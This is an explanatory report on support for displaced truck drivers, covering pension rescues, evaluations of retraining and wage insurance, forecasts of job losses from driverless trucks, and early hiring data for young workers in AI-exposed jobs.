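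As unionised carriers disappeared after deregulation, these funds had fewer working members for each retiree. Investment losses weakened them further. By the mid-2010s the largest Teamster fund, Central States, was paying out more than three dollars in pensions for every dollar it collected from employers. In 2015 it asked to cut benefits under a 2014 law that let failing funds do so, but the Treasury refused in 2016. The fund expected to run out of money within about ten years. Federal pension insurance would then have paid at most $12,870 a year to someone with 30 years' service.

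The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 gave grants to failing pension funds. In December 2022 the government approved about $36 billion for Central States, or roughly $100,000 for each of its more than 350,000 members. Without the grant, they faced pension cuts of about 60 percent.

A driver who lost a union job at 40 in 1982 was 80 by the time of the pension rescue. The rescue protected the pension that driver had already earned, but paid nothing for forty years of lower wages or for the pension credits that a longer union career would have brought. Drivers displaced before they qualified for a pension got nothing. Taxpayers paid for the rescue, although shippers had received much of the benefit of cheaper freight.

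### Did protection delay change or make it possible?

| Scheme | What triggered help | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway mergers, from 1936 | Job or pay loss from a merger | The railways | Mergers went ahead, with compensation |
| Conrail, from 1976 | Losses from reorganising bankrupt railways | Treasury | Fund empty by 1980 |
| Airline payments, 1978 | Large cuts caused mainly by deregulation | Treasury, in theory | No payments |
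| Airline hiring right, 1978 | Layoff within ten years | Airlines, by giving priority | Rules in force from 1986, little used |
| West Coast docks, from 1960 | Retirement, or too little work | Employers | New methods accepted, fewer dockers |
| Trucking pensions, 2021 | Failing pension fund | Treasury | Full pensions restored or preserved |

Northrup argues that job protection can stop changes that would save jobs. When Southwest bought Muse Air in 1985, it said it would not complete the original deal if the government imposed protection. Muse was in serious financial trouble, so without a sale all its employees might have lost their jobs. Midway made a similar threat about buying Air Florida. Both airlines had an interest in making these threats, and nobody can tell whether they would have carried them out. The 1933 freeze is better evidence that protection delays mergers, although railways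 had other reasons not to merge during the Depression.

Griffin sees the payments as a fair share of the gains for people whose lives a merger disrupts. The Supreme Court gave a more practical reason in 1939, that treating employees decently would help the government's railway merger policy succeed. The best example is on the docks, where the ILWU could have fought the new methods port by port and employers paid for its cooperation. Both views can be right, because a fixed payment only makes a merger more expensive, while a ban on job cuts removes most of the reason for it.

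None of these schemes had a comparison group. Railway workers and dockers had strong unions and few employers, and customers could not easily bypass them. The bargaining power that won them protection could also have kept their pay high without it. Truckers had a strong union too, but after 1980 shippers could quickly switch to non-union carriers, so employers had much less reason to offer protection in exchange for the union's consent.

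## Trials of retraining, job-search help and wage insurance

Displaced truck drivers had no program of their own, so they could use only what the government offers displaced workers in general, namely money for retraining, help finding a job and, for some people over 50 who lost work to foreign trade, wage insurance that replaced part of the pay they lost by taking a lower-paid job. Economists can judge this help better than job protection because they can compare people who got it with similar people who did not. These comparisons did not single out truckers, but they do include workers displaced from other jobs who trained to drive trucks.

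### Retraining after job losses from trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which ran from 1962 to 2022, served workers who lost their jobs to imports or because their employer moved production abroad. Workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Department of Labor. If an investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant within a set period could get free training, usually for up to two years, and extra unemployment benefits while they trained. From 2009 to 2022, TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people, or about $27,000 each, according to figures in Hyman, Kovak and Leive's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024).

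Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared people who used TAA after losing manufacturing jobs, mostly in 2005 and 2006, with other laid-off manufacturing workers from the same areas. The law entitled every approved worker to the help, so they could not assign it at random. They matched the two groups on age, pay, job tenure, health, occupation and many other characteristics, and interviewed them until about four years after the layoff. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, and 51 percent gained a qualification. The comparison group averaged 6 weeks, and 21 percent gained a qualification.

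| Year after claiming unemployment benefits | Weeks worked, TAA participants | Weeks worked, comparison group | Earnings, TAA participants | Earnings, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 25.5 | $3,053 | $15,728 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 37.8 | $9,574 | $22,561 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 37.1 | $13,548 | $20,999 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | $15,917 | $19,189 |

Over the four years, participants earned about $37,000 less than the comparison group. Most of that gap opened while they were in class, but in the fourth year they still earned $3,300 less while working nearly as many weeks. Participants under 30 had caught up by about the middle of the third year, but those aged 60 and over did not catch up within the four years. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used this evaluation and three earlier ones to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

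The comparison may be unfair to TAA. More than 80 percent of participants used up their ordinary unemployment benefits, against about 45 percent of the comparison group. Some may have stayed on benefits because TAA let them train, which would be an effect of the programme. Others may have turned to TAA because they could not find work, and would have done badly anyway. Among people who had used up their benefits, TAA participants were more likely than the comparison group to be working at the end of the four years and earned about the same. Schochet and colleagues think the true effect lies between the two estimates.

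### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a way around this problem. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators largely according to how busy they were, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so similar groups of workers could have quite different chances of getting help. An investigator who was 10 percentage points more lenient raised a typical worker's chance of approval by about 6 points. Hyman used payroll records for about 300,000 people between 1990 and 2011 to compare workers from the same industry whose petitions went to lenient and strict investigators.

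Ten years after the decision, approved workers had earned about $50,000 more in total than they otherwise would have. They gave up about $10,000 in income while training, then for several years earned more than workers who were not approved. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, approved workers were also much more likely to move to another region or industry.

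Using the differences between investigators, Hyman found that TAA raised earnings by $10,256 a year. A simple comparison of the same people would have suggested that it did harm, because approved workers earned $964 a year less after training than workers whose petitions failed. Approved workers evidently had worse prospects to begin with, and matching on recorded characteristics may not have removed such a difference from the 2012 evaluation.

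The two studies also differ in timing. Many of Schochet and colleagues' trainees left class during the recession that began in December 2007, while people in the comparison group had often found jobs before it. Among people who claimed benefits in 2006 or later, both groups faced the recession, and TAA made no difference to earnings in the fourth year. The interviews covered only four years, which left little time for training to raise earnings, while Hyman's records covered ten.

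The $50,000 estimate is also open to doubt. It averages over everyone whose petition succeeded, whether or not they used TAA. If between a quarter and a half of them used it and received all of the gain, they would have gained $100,000 to $200,000 each. These workers had earned about $27,000 a year before the layoff, so a course of two years or less would have raised their earnings by roughly four to seven years' pay. The estimate also describes borderline petitions, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject, and these came mostly from stand-alone factories.

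The yearly gains shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman suggests that short vocational courses taught skills that employers soon stopped wanting, and notes that gains did not fade in states where people trained for longer. But those states may have differed in other ways, and the gains may have faded because workers without TAA caught up as they found better jobs. Counting the cost of training, extended benefits and lost earnings, Hyman estimates the return to society at 0 to 9 percent a year, depending on how much harm the taxes that fund the program do.

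### Other training, and the years left to use it

The federal government also pays for training through its Adult and Dislocated Worker programmes, which do not require a link to trade. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) reported a randomised trial of these programmes with about 35,000 people in 28 areas. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, a second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get staff help and money for training. Thirty months later, staff help had raised earnings, but adding the offer of training money had not. Many people without the money had found other ways to pay for courses, so the trial measured the value of the grant better than the value of training.

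After their Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues looked at displaced workers who attended community college in Washington State in the early 1990s. Among those aged 35 and over, a year of college raised long-term earnings by about 8 percent for men and 10 percent for women. Younger workers gained about as much per year of college. Most of the gain came from technical, maths and science courses. These workers chose to enrol, so some may have been more determined than those who did not.

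Retraining that raises pay by 8 percent can still lose money for an older worker. Suppose a displaced driver turns down an immediate job at $45,000 to spend a year at college, then earns 8 percent more. Leaving aside tuition and unemployment benefits, the driver gives up $45,000 to gain $3,600 a year, and needs twelve and a half years to recover the lost pay. A 40-year-old would break even at about 53, but a 57-year-old who retires at 65 would recover little more than half. If finding a job would have taken six months, the driver gives up only half as much pay, and the 57-year-old breaks even at 64.

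*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) shows the same decline with age in records covering millions of trainees. By its measure, retraining succeeded for 75 percent of teenagers, about 65 percent of people in their early twenties, 53 percent of those aged 50 to 54 and 50 percent of those aged 55 to 59. The measure depends partly on wage growth, which favours young people because their pay would have risen without any course. A 55-year-old who leaves a well-paid job has to match a high wage to count as a success. The figures are therefore better evidence of who recovers after training than of what the training did.

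*Sectoral programmes*, which prepare people for jobs in one industry where employers are hiring, have had the most encouraging results in trials of training. They screen applicants, teach job skills and habits such as punctuality, and help people find work. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised evaluations of several such programmes and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training, mainly because people got into better-paying industries and occupations.

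Displaced truckers are not much like the people in these trials. The programmes recruited low-paid workers, and one of the best known, Year Up, took only people aged 18 to 24. A 22-year-old who moves from a shop to an office job in a bank gains by entering an industry that pays well, while a 57-year-old union driver has just lost a job in one. The same programme might help that driver find work, but the driver would be coming from a job that paid $90,000 a year rather than the minimum wage. Young truckload recruits who leave after a few months are more like the trial participants.

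### Truck driving as a retraining course

Truck driving is one of the most common courses that displaced workers take with public money. It suits them because it takes only a few months, while people who trained under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent an average of 54 weeks in class. Suppose a laid-off machine operator could earn $40,000 in the next available job, or $47,000 as a driver after a three-month course. The course would cost $10,000 in lost pay, which the higher wage would make up in under a year and a half, so it would be worth taking even at 57.

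Truck-driving courses also lead to the job more often than most training does. Schochet and colleagues found that 37 percent of people who took occupational training under TAA were working in the occupation they had trained for when interviewed. The share was over half for transportation and material moving, which includes truck driving, and about a third for office work, healthcare support, and repair and maintenance. People who choose transport may be keener to use their training, but a standard licence and steady hiring probably help.

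Truck driving was not always such a common choice. According to Hyman, the occupations TAA trainees most often aimed for between 2001 and 2007 were computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. The first three are office jobs in which computers have since taken over much of the work. A popular course can send people into an occupation that is about to shrink, and the same could happen to people who earn a driving licence today.

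If driverless trucks reduce the number of driving jobs, the first people to lose out may be warehouse workers, machine operators and others who would have retrained as drivers, because carriers could avoid layoffs by hiring fewer new drivers. These workers have few other ways to get a job with above-average pay within a few months, and layoff counts would not include them.

Training for a commercial driving licence, the course that works best for other displaced workers, is no use to displaced truckers because they already hold one. Those who can get hired by another carrier don't need retraining, while the rest need a longer course in something else, at an age when longer courses pay off least.

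### Help with finding a job

Job-search help costs much less than training, and the gains are small. In 2009, Nevada randomly assigned some new benefit claimants to an interview that checked their eligibility and helped them look for work. Michaelides and Mueser (2018) found that these claimants drew benefits for about three weeks less than the others. The scheme cost about $200 a person, less than it saved in benefits. Part of the saving in schemes like this can come from people who haven't found a job but give up their benefits to avoid the interview.

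Three extra weeks of work are worth having, but they make up for only a small part of what a displaced worker loses. At the median pay of a heavy truck driver, they bring in about $3,300. The 57-year-old driver whose pay permanently fell by a quarter would lose over $200,000 by age 65.

Most states now run similar interviews, and a new study suggests they may help older people more. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026) estimates that selection for the state's scheme raised wages for all groups of claimants, and most for older workers, even as a share of their former pay. The scheme did less to help better-educated and higher-paid workers find jobs, but they still spent nearly two weeks less on benefits. The age results are less certain than the average effect because they come from a statistical method that predicts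 an effect for each person from their characteristics. They also differ from the usual pattern, in which older workers gain least. A year of college takes up a much larger share of a 60-year-old's remaining working life than a 30-year-old's, while an hour with an adviser takes up little at either age.

Cash bonuses for finding a job quickly are another cheap option, which American states tested in randomised trials, mostly in the 1980s. The bonuses were about a tenth as large as a typical wage insurance payment, and Hyman and colleagues note that their effect on employment was correspondingly small. A bonus is also the same regardless of what the new job pays, so it does little for someone whose main problem is that every available job pays less than the old one.

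### How wage insurance pays

*Wage insurance* is a temporary payment that covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. TAA offered it to people aged 50 and over as an alternative to training. It paid half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, and only if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The two years began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out (usually after 26 weeks), whichever came first.

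The table applies these rules to three drivers in their fifties, assuming that all lost their jobs to trade and so qualified for TAA.

| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pay | $60,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| New pay | $46,000 | $46,000 | $67,500 |
| Months without work | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Half the yearly pay gap | $7,000 | $7,000 | $11,250 |
| Months of payments allowed | 24 | 16 | 0 |
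| Total payment | $10,000 | $9,333 | $0 |

Driver A gets $7,000 in the first year and $3,000 in the second, which brings the total to the $10,000 limit. Driver B found work after eight of the 24 months had passed. Driver C, a union driver who moved to a non-union carrier, gets nothing because the new job pays more than $50,000.

Driver C's case would be common, because more than half of heavy truck drivers earn over $50,000. Even without the $50,000 limit, $10,000 would cover less than 5 percent of what a 57-year-old driver would lose by age 65 after such a pay cut. Wage insurance on these terms helps most when someone moves from a middle wage to a low one, such as from driving to warehouse work.

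### What wage insurance did at age 50

Hyman and colleagues compared people who lost their jobs shortly before and shortly after turning 50. Both groups could get TAA training and extended benefits, but only the older group could get wage insurance as soon as they found work. The study covers 28,000 workers with approved petitions, most of whom lost their jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, and uses payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia. Because people just under 50 could become eligible if they were still looking for work when they turned 50, Hyman and colleagues left out those who reached that age within a year and a half after being laid off.

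Another complication is that disability benefits are easier to get from age 50, and some people stop working when they qualify. To measure this effect, Hyman and colleagues studied 48,500 workers whose TAA petitions had failed, for whom only the disability rules changed at 50.

| Change at age 50, two years after the layoff | Approved petitions | Failed petitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
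| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Nearly half of the estimated effect therefore depends on the assumption that approved workers would have stopped working at 50 as the others did. A check at age 55 supports this assumption. Disability rules loosen again at that age while wage insurance stays the same, and employment among approved workers fell by about as much as it had among the others at 50. Without any adjustment for the drop at 50, the estimated gain in employment is still close to 9 percentage points.

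Over four years, workers eligible for wage insurance earned $18,260 (27 percent) more than ineligible workers, not counting the insurance payments. They found their first new job about three months sooner, and their starting pay was no lower. The main worry about the scheme was that subsidizing low-paid work might tempt people to settle for bad jobs. Hyman and colleagues think eligible workers did accept lower offers than they otherwise would have, but also got better offers because they looked earlier, and employers offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time.

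The gain in employment disappeared by the end of the fourth year. About 80 percent of people found work at some point in those four years whether or not they were eligible for wage insurance, so the scheme brought people back to work sooner but did not clearly bring back more of them. That limits how much it could help a driver in their late fifties, whose biggest loss would come from never working again. The people studied were also close to 50, with perhaps fifteen years of work ahead, so the results can't show how a 60-year-old would respond. Wage insurance also did not move people into growing industries, which some of its early supporters had hoped it would.

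### Who pays for it

The scheme appears to have saved the government money. Hyman and colleagues estimate that it cost about $3,100 per eligible person, including administration, and returned $10,818 in extra tax and lower unemployment benefits. Few social programmes for adults recover as much relative to their cost. The savings on benefits would be smaller outside TAA, which could pay extended benefits for more than two years. Ordinary benefits stop after about six months, and people just under 50 in the study were out of work for nearly eighteen months, so getting them back to work a few months sooner would often save nothing on benefits. The extra tax alone, a little under half of the total, would still cover the cost if the effect on earnings were the same.

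It is hard to say whether a national scheme would have the same effect. Fewer than 0.3 percent of new benefit claimants qualified for TAA wage insurance. That was too few to give employers a reason to offer lower wages and count on the government to make up part of the difference, and eligible workers took few jobs that others would have filled. In a scheme open to millions, employers could cut their offers and eligible workers could take many more of those jobs. Hyman and colleagues also studied mainly firms where they expected workers to know about TAA wage insurance. Their estimates of the four-year gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly they chose these firms.

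*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021), an earlier study by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, found a much smaller effect. It used Virginia records to compare people in their early fifties with people in their late forties, and concluded that wage insurance and training might lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run. Hyman and colleagues now say that this kind of comparison understates the effect, because people do worse after a layoff the older they are, which hides the jump at 50.

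### Trials in Canada and Germany

Canada's Earnings Supplement Project, a randomised trial in five cities, tested a more generous payment. It covered 75 percent of the pay gap for two years, so Driver A would have received $10,500 a year. But workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to collect it, and few did. The effects were modest, which the evaluators attributed to the deadline. Among Americans eligible for TAA wage insurance who went back to work, over 40 percent took longer than 26 weeks, so a similar deadline would have excluded them. TAA had such a deadline until 2009, and few people used its wage insurance before then.

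Germany offered displaced workers aged 50 and over half of the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. When researchers told some of them about the scheme, awareness rose but participation hardly did, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job. Drivers who are offered work at short notice are unlikely to delay starting in order to apply.

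Though neither trial shows that wage insurance fails, both show that an offer of money changes little if people learn of it too late or cannot meet its conditions. TAA had the same problem. About half of eligible workers used any significant TAA service, and only about 53 percent of those surveyed had heard of its wage insurance.

### TAA in late 2026

TAA stopped accepting new groups of workers on 1 July 2022, after Congress let its authority lapse. People who had already qualified can still receive benefits, which Congress continues to fund, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) reports 6,886 participants in the 2023 fiscal year, of whom 3,110 were still receiving help at the end of it. The programme's funding fell from $509 million in 2022 to $47 million in 2026, and the administration asked for $28.8 million for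 2027, according to the Department of Labor's *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances*. The U.S. House's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would revive the programme.

The lapse made little direct difference to truckers, because few had qualified. In 2021 about three quarters of the workers covered came from manufacturing, according to Gresser's *The Trade Adjustment Assistance program expired June 30* (2022). Yellow's drivers could not have claimed wage insurance, because they had not lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that TAA failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. The requirement that trade caused the job loss excluded some, and others never heard that they qualified.

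New federal money is going into short courses instead. From July 2026, Pell grants, which help low-income students pay for college, can also cover job training lasting 8 to 15 weeks. At the end of August, colleges around the country were still seeking approval for their courses, according to PBS News' *Students see openings to afford short-term job training with Pell grant expansion* (2026). To qualify, a course must place at least 70 percent of its graduates in jobs. Truck-driving courses could meet that requirement more easily than most while carriers are short of drivers. The grants do not replace lost pay, so displaced workers still have to live on unemployment benefits or savings during the course.

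## Forecasts and early data on driverless trucks and AI-exposed jobs

People who train as truck drivers today are counting on carriers to need them for decades. A very small number of driverless trucks already carry freight on American highways. AI systems have spread much further in office work, where economists now have a few years of hiring data.

### Driverless trucks in late 2026

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automated driving by level. At Level 3, a person stays in the cab to take over when the system cannot handle a situation, so the carrier still pays a driver. At Level 4, the truck drives itself with nobody on board, within a limited area or on set routes, and the system can request help from people elsewhere. According to Fong, developers are aiming for Level 4 rather than Level 3.

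Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that automates heavy trucks, expected to have 10 trucks running without a driver at the end of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). In its first-quarter 2026 results, the company said it was on track to have hundreds on the road within the year (Aurora, 2026). In July it launched a new generation of trucks and kept that target (Aurora, 2026). The carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500. Roush, which builds the trucks, wants to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

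A rival, Kodiak AI (2026), had 35 customer-owned trucks running with nobody in the cab by the middle of the year and planned to start long-distance driverless work by year-end. A photograph in Knutsson's *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs* (2026) shows that at least some of its trucks use private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region. Waabi, another developer, is also confident that its system is ready for commercial use. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

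These companies together probably have no more than a few hundred driverless trucks in service, in a country with over two million heavy truck drivers. Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. At about 100,000 miles a year, one long-distance driver would take four or five years to cover that distance.

Aurora's revenue tripled from a year earlier to $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Wilder's *Analysts’ Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)* (2026). An ordinary truck that runs 25,000 miles in a quarter at $2 a mile brings in $50,000, so Aurora took in about as much as 60 such trucks. It lost 12 cents a share that quarter, or roughly $240 million. Its growth therefore depends on investors continuing to fund it until the trucks become cheaper to build and run. Aurora expects its partner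 to start making a cheaper third generation of the hardware in the second half of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

The law has been changing too. A carrier needs permission from every state along a route. Texas and Arizona were friendly to driverless trucks early on, and in April 2026 California allowed companies to test them, which opened the way to a route from the warehouses east of Los Angeles to Fort Worth. The Department of Transportation has also let driverless trucks that stop on a motorway shoulder use warning lights on the cab instead of warning triangles, which somebody had to get out and place on the road behind the trailer.

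A bill from California congressman Vince Fong would override state laws and set one national framework. It is now part of the Build America 250 Act, a transport bill that was still before Congress at the end of September. The Department of Transportation is working on its own update of the federal rules, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

### Forecasts of jobs lost

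In the best-known American forecast, *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that driverless trucks could replace up to 294,000 long-distance drivers, equal to about a seventh of today's heavy truck drivers. He assumed that trucks would drive themselves on motorways and people would drive them at either end. *Are Autonomous Trucks Job Killers?* (Lockwood, 2018) reports that about 83,000 of these jobs were good ones, with stable careers and average pay of $60,000 to $70,000 a year. The other 211,000 paid $46,000 to $53,000 and had high turnover.

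Viscelli expected the industry to create many local driving and delivery jobs, perhaps more than it lost, but at about half the pay. Current wages allow a rough check. Light truck drivers, who do most local delivery, earned a median of $21.57 an hour in 2025, or about $45,000 for a full year. Prices rose by a little over a quarter between 2018 and 2025, so the jobs Viscelli classed as good would pay about $77,000 to $90,000 in 2025 dollars. A driver who moved to a typical delivery job would earn 50 to 58 percent as much as in one of those jobs, or 66 to 76 percent as much as in one of the poorer long-distance jobs. Viscelli's estimate of half is therefore about right for drivers leaving the good jobs and too low for the rest, unless they become contractors, whom the wage figures leave out.

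Eight years after Viscelli's estimate, driverless trucks have had no visible effect on the number of driving jobs. The industry has shrunk since early 2023, but weak freight demand and the licence rules explain that better, and by September 2026 carriers were short of drivers. This does not refute Viscelli, who estimated how many jobs would be at risk once the technology worked.

*Will autonomous vehicles take truck drivers' jobs?*, a 2026 commentary by Seger, an industry consultant, cites a much larger forecast with three phases. The first would remove 30,000 to 80,000 driving jobs on easy routes in the Sunbelt, and the last would remove 1 to 2 million between 2035 and 2045. Only about 340,000 to 520,000 people, between a sixth and a quarter of heavy truck drivers, do long-distance truckload work. Losses of 1 to 2 million would therefore require automating a great deal of local driving as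 well, which is harder because it involves loading docks, city streets and building sites. The companies now running driverless trucks are concentrating on easier work.

Seger also expects new jobs monitoring trucks from control rooms, inspecting them at transfer yards and repairing their sensors, and cites an estimate of 280,000 to 500,000 such jobs. He thinks they would suit young people who want to sleep at home. He may well be right, but the technician jobs seem a poor fit for a 57-year-old long-distance driver.

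The most reassuring forecast is a simulation that the US Department of Transportation published in 2021. According to Seger's summary, the switch to driverless trucks could take more than 20 years, and normal turnover would let carriers make it without mass layoffs. Even with fast adoption, only 1.7 percent of long-distance drivers would be lost each year. That figure probably covers only the layoffs that remain after carriers have stopped replacing people who leave. If it covered every job lost, long-distance driving jobs would fall by just 29 percent in 20 years, which is slow for a fast-adoption scenario. If it covers only layoffs, and there are 340,000 to 520,000 long-distance drivers, about 6,000 to 9,000 would be laid off each year.

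### How many jobs turnover can absorb

The simulation's conclusion depends on how fast drivers leave the occupation voluntarily. If 10 percent leave each year and carriers hire nobody, the number of drivers falls by 41 percent in five years and 65 percent in ten. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a similar rate of 10.4 percent, or about 228,600 departures a year from roughly 2.2 million jobs. In household surveys from 2003 to 2017, about 18 percent of for-hire drivers who still had a job a year later were working in another occupation.

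| Drivers who leave each year | Fall after 5 years | Fall after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 41% | 65% |
| 10.4 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 42% | 67% |
| 18 percent (household surveys) | 63% | 86% |
| 10 percent at first, from two different groups | 36% | 53% |

The Bureau's rate is the better guide for this purpose. The survey rate is probably too high because it includes coding errors and people who leave driving briefly and come back, though it misses drivers who retire.

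The last row reflects that some drivers are much more likely to leave than others. Suppose 40 percent of drivers are restless and leave at a rate of 20 percent a year, while the other 60 percent are settled and leave at 3.3 percent. The overall rate starts at 10 percent, but most of the restless drivers soon leave. After ten years the rate has dropped to about 5 percent, and 91 percent of the remaining drivers are settled.

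The settled group will mostly be older drivers with long tenure, who would give up seniority, pension credits and often pay by moving. They are the last to leave and lose the most from a layoff. Many drivers now over 55 would retire within the ten years. Those now aged 45 to 54 would then be 55 to 64, the age group below retirement age in which long-serving workers find it hardest to get back into work.

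Turnover would also reduce the workforce most slowly in the best jobs. Truckload carriers could quickly eliminate the 211,000 poorer jobs because so many of their drivers quit each year. If the 83,000 good jobs had the turnover of less-than-truckload carriers, 11.7 percent a year, about 45,000 of the drivers would still be there after five years.

The pace of adoption matters as much as the exit rate, because new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then fast. The next table applies this to Viscelli's 294,000 jobs. It assumes that carriers add 1,000 driverless trucks in 2027 and twice as many in each following year, that each truck does the work of two drivers because it needs no rest, and that 10 percent of the remaining drivers leave each year. The growth rates are made up to show the effect of timing.

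| Year | New driverless trucks | Driving jobs replaced | Drivers who leave anyway | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 115,000 | 0 |
| 2031 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 26,000 | 6,000 |
| 2032 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |
| 2033 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 17,000 | 111,000 |
| 2034 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 36,000 |

Although the change takes eight years, two thirds of the jobs end in layoffs. For the first four years, carriers lay off no one and have to hire about 85,000 recruits to replace people who leave. Nearly all the layoffs then come in three years. A steady loss of 37,000 jobs a year over the same eight years would cause fewer layoffs, because carriers would start to cut back on hiring from the beginning.

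Drivers laid off from long-distance work could look for other driving jobs. At the same exit rate, about 177,000 of the other heavy-truck jobs would come open each year, enough in theory for even the 111,000 people laid off in the worst year. But they would take nearly two thirds of those openings, and so many experienced applicants would probably hold down pay.

Actual adoption of driverless trucks may never double every year. In a fleet study that Seger cites, adoption of fuel-saving powertrains, one of the faster innovations in American trucking, rose from about 15 percent in 2003 to nearly 55 percent in 2023. But carriers have a much stronger reason to adopt driverless trucks quickly, because removing the driver eliminates the largest cost of running a fleet, not just some of the fuel bill.

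### Whether workers are already avoiding truck driving

If people expect machines to take over a job, some of the adjustment should happen before the machines arrive. Cavounidis and colleagues looked for the teamster pattern among modern truck drivers by comparing men's moves into and out of truck driving in 2015 to 2018 with those in 2005 and 2006. To account for changes that affected everyone, they compared the results with moves in six occupations that drivers often come from or go to and that computers seemed unlikely to threaten, such as farm managers, cooks and office supervisors.

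Far fewer men aged 30 to 45 took up truck driving than the comparison implied, and more older men did, except those close to retirement. Drivers aged 46 to 56 were also more likely to stay. This pattern is much like that of the teamsters in the 1910s. But men aged 30 and under took up truck driving at about the expected rate, although the model predicts they would be the most reluctant.

Cavounidis and colleagues call the evidence on truckers "very mixed". Whether drivers' pay looks high or their numbers look low depends on the data and the comparison group, and the researchers chose not to publish their weak results on pay for fear of misleading readers. They think it would be premature to say that drivers are already responding to the threat of automation. They also note that driverless trucks have seemed five years away for a decade. In one survey, drivers thought the trucks would arrive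 too late to matter for all but the youngest drivers, but people who expect to be replaced soon are less likely to be drivers.

Two other things could explain these ages. The years 2005 and 2006 were a boom, when construction and freight companies were hiring, while the later period followed a deep recession. In addition, five of the six comparison occupations are management or supervisory jobs, where careers differ from drivers' careers. Still, if older drivers really are more likely to stay, fewer will leave voluntarily when carriers need to shrink.

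### Occupations at risk from computers

The second modern test in the same study covers the whole labour market. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues matched these estimates to household surveys for 301 large occupations and tracked each occupation from 2005 to 2019. The table compares an occupation with an estimated probability of 100% to one with a probability of 0%.

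| Difference per year, 2005 to 2019 | All 301 occupations | Only those that grew from 2005 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | 3.5% slower | 2.3% slower |
| Growth in weekly earnings | 0.37% faster | 0.21% faster |
| Average age of workers | 0.06 years more | 0.04 years more |

The second column leaves out occupations that were already shrinking, where computers may have arrived by then. Employment lagged and pay grew faster in both columns. If employers had simply wanted fewer workers, pay should have lagged too, so Cavounidis and colleagues conclude that workers were staying away.

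The gain in earnings is small, at 3 to 5 percent over the 14 years, and arose partly because the workers who remained were older and better educated, and such workers earn more. Once the researchers adjusted individual workers' pay for age, schooling and other characteristics, the estimate for the full period fell by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero. The estimate for 2013 to 2019 barely changed, at about 0.9 percent a year. Among people who stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, pay also rose slightly faster where the risk was higher.

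Higher minimum wages are another possible explanation. Frey and Osborne rated many low-paid occupations as high-risk, and a number of states raised their minimum wages after 2013. Those increases would raise pay in these occupations and might also slow hiring, even if fear of computers played no part. They don't explain the ageing as well, but it amounts to less than a year in total.

### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

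Newer data cover the period since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022. In the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs is 19 percent below that of their peers, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). This is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. For example, a 15 percent fall in the exposed jobs would produce this gap if employment among the peers had risen by 5 percent.

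Since late 2022, French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak labour market.

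Fewer young people are entering AI-exposed jobs, as happened with the teamsters, and the same fear may be the cause. A simpler explanation is that employers use AI for tasks they used to give to beginners. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what else should happen.

| | Workers fear the job will disappear | Employers need fewer beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Young people starting | Fewer | Fewer |
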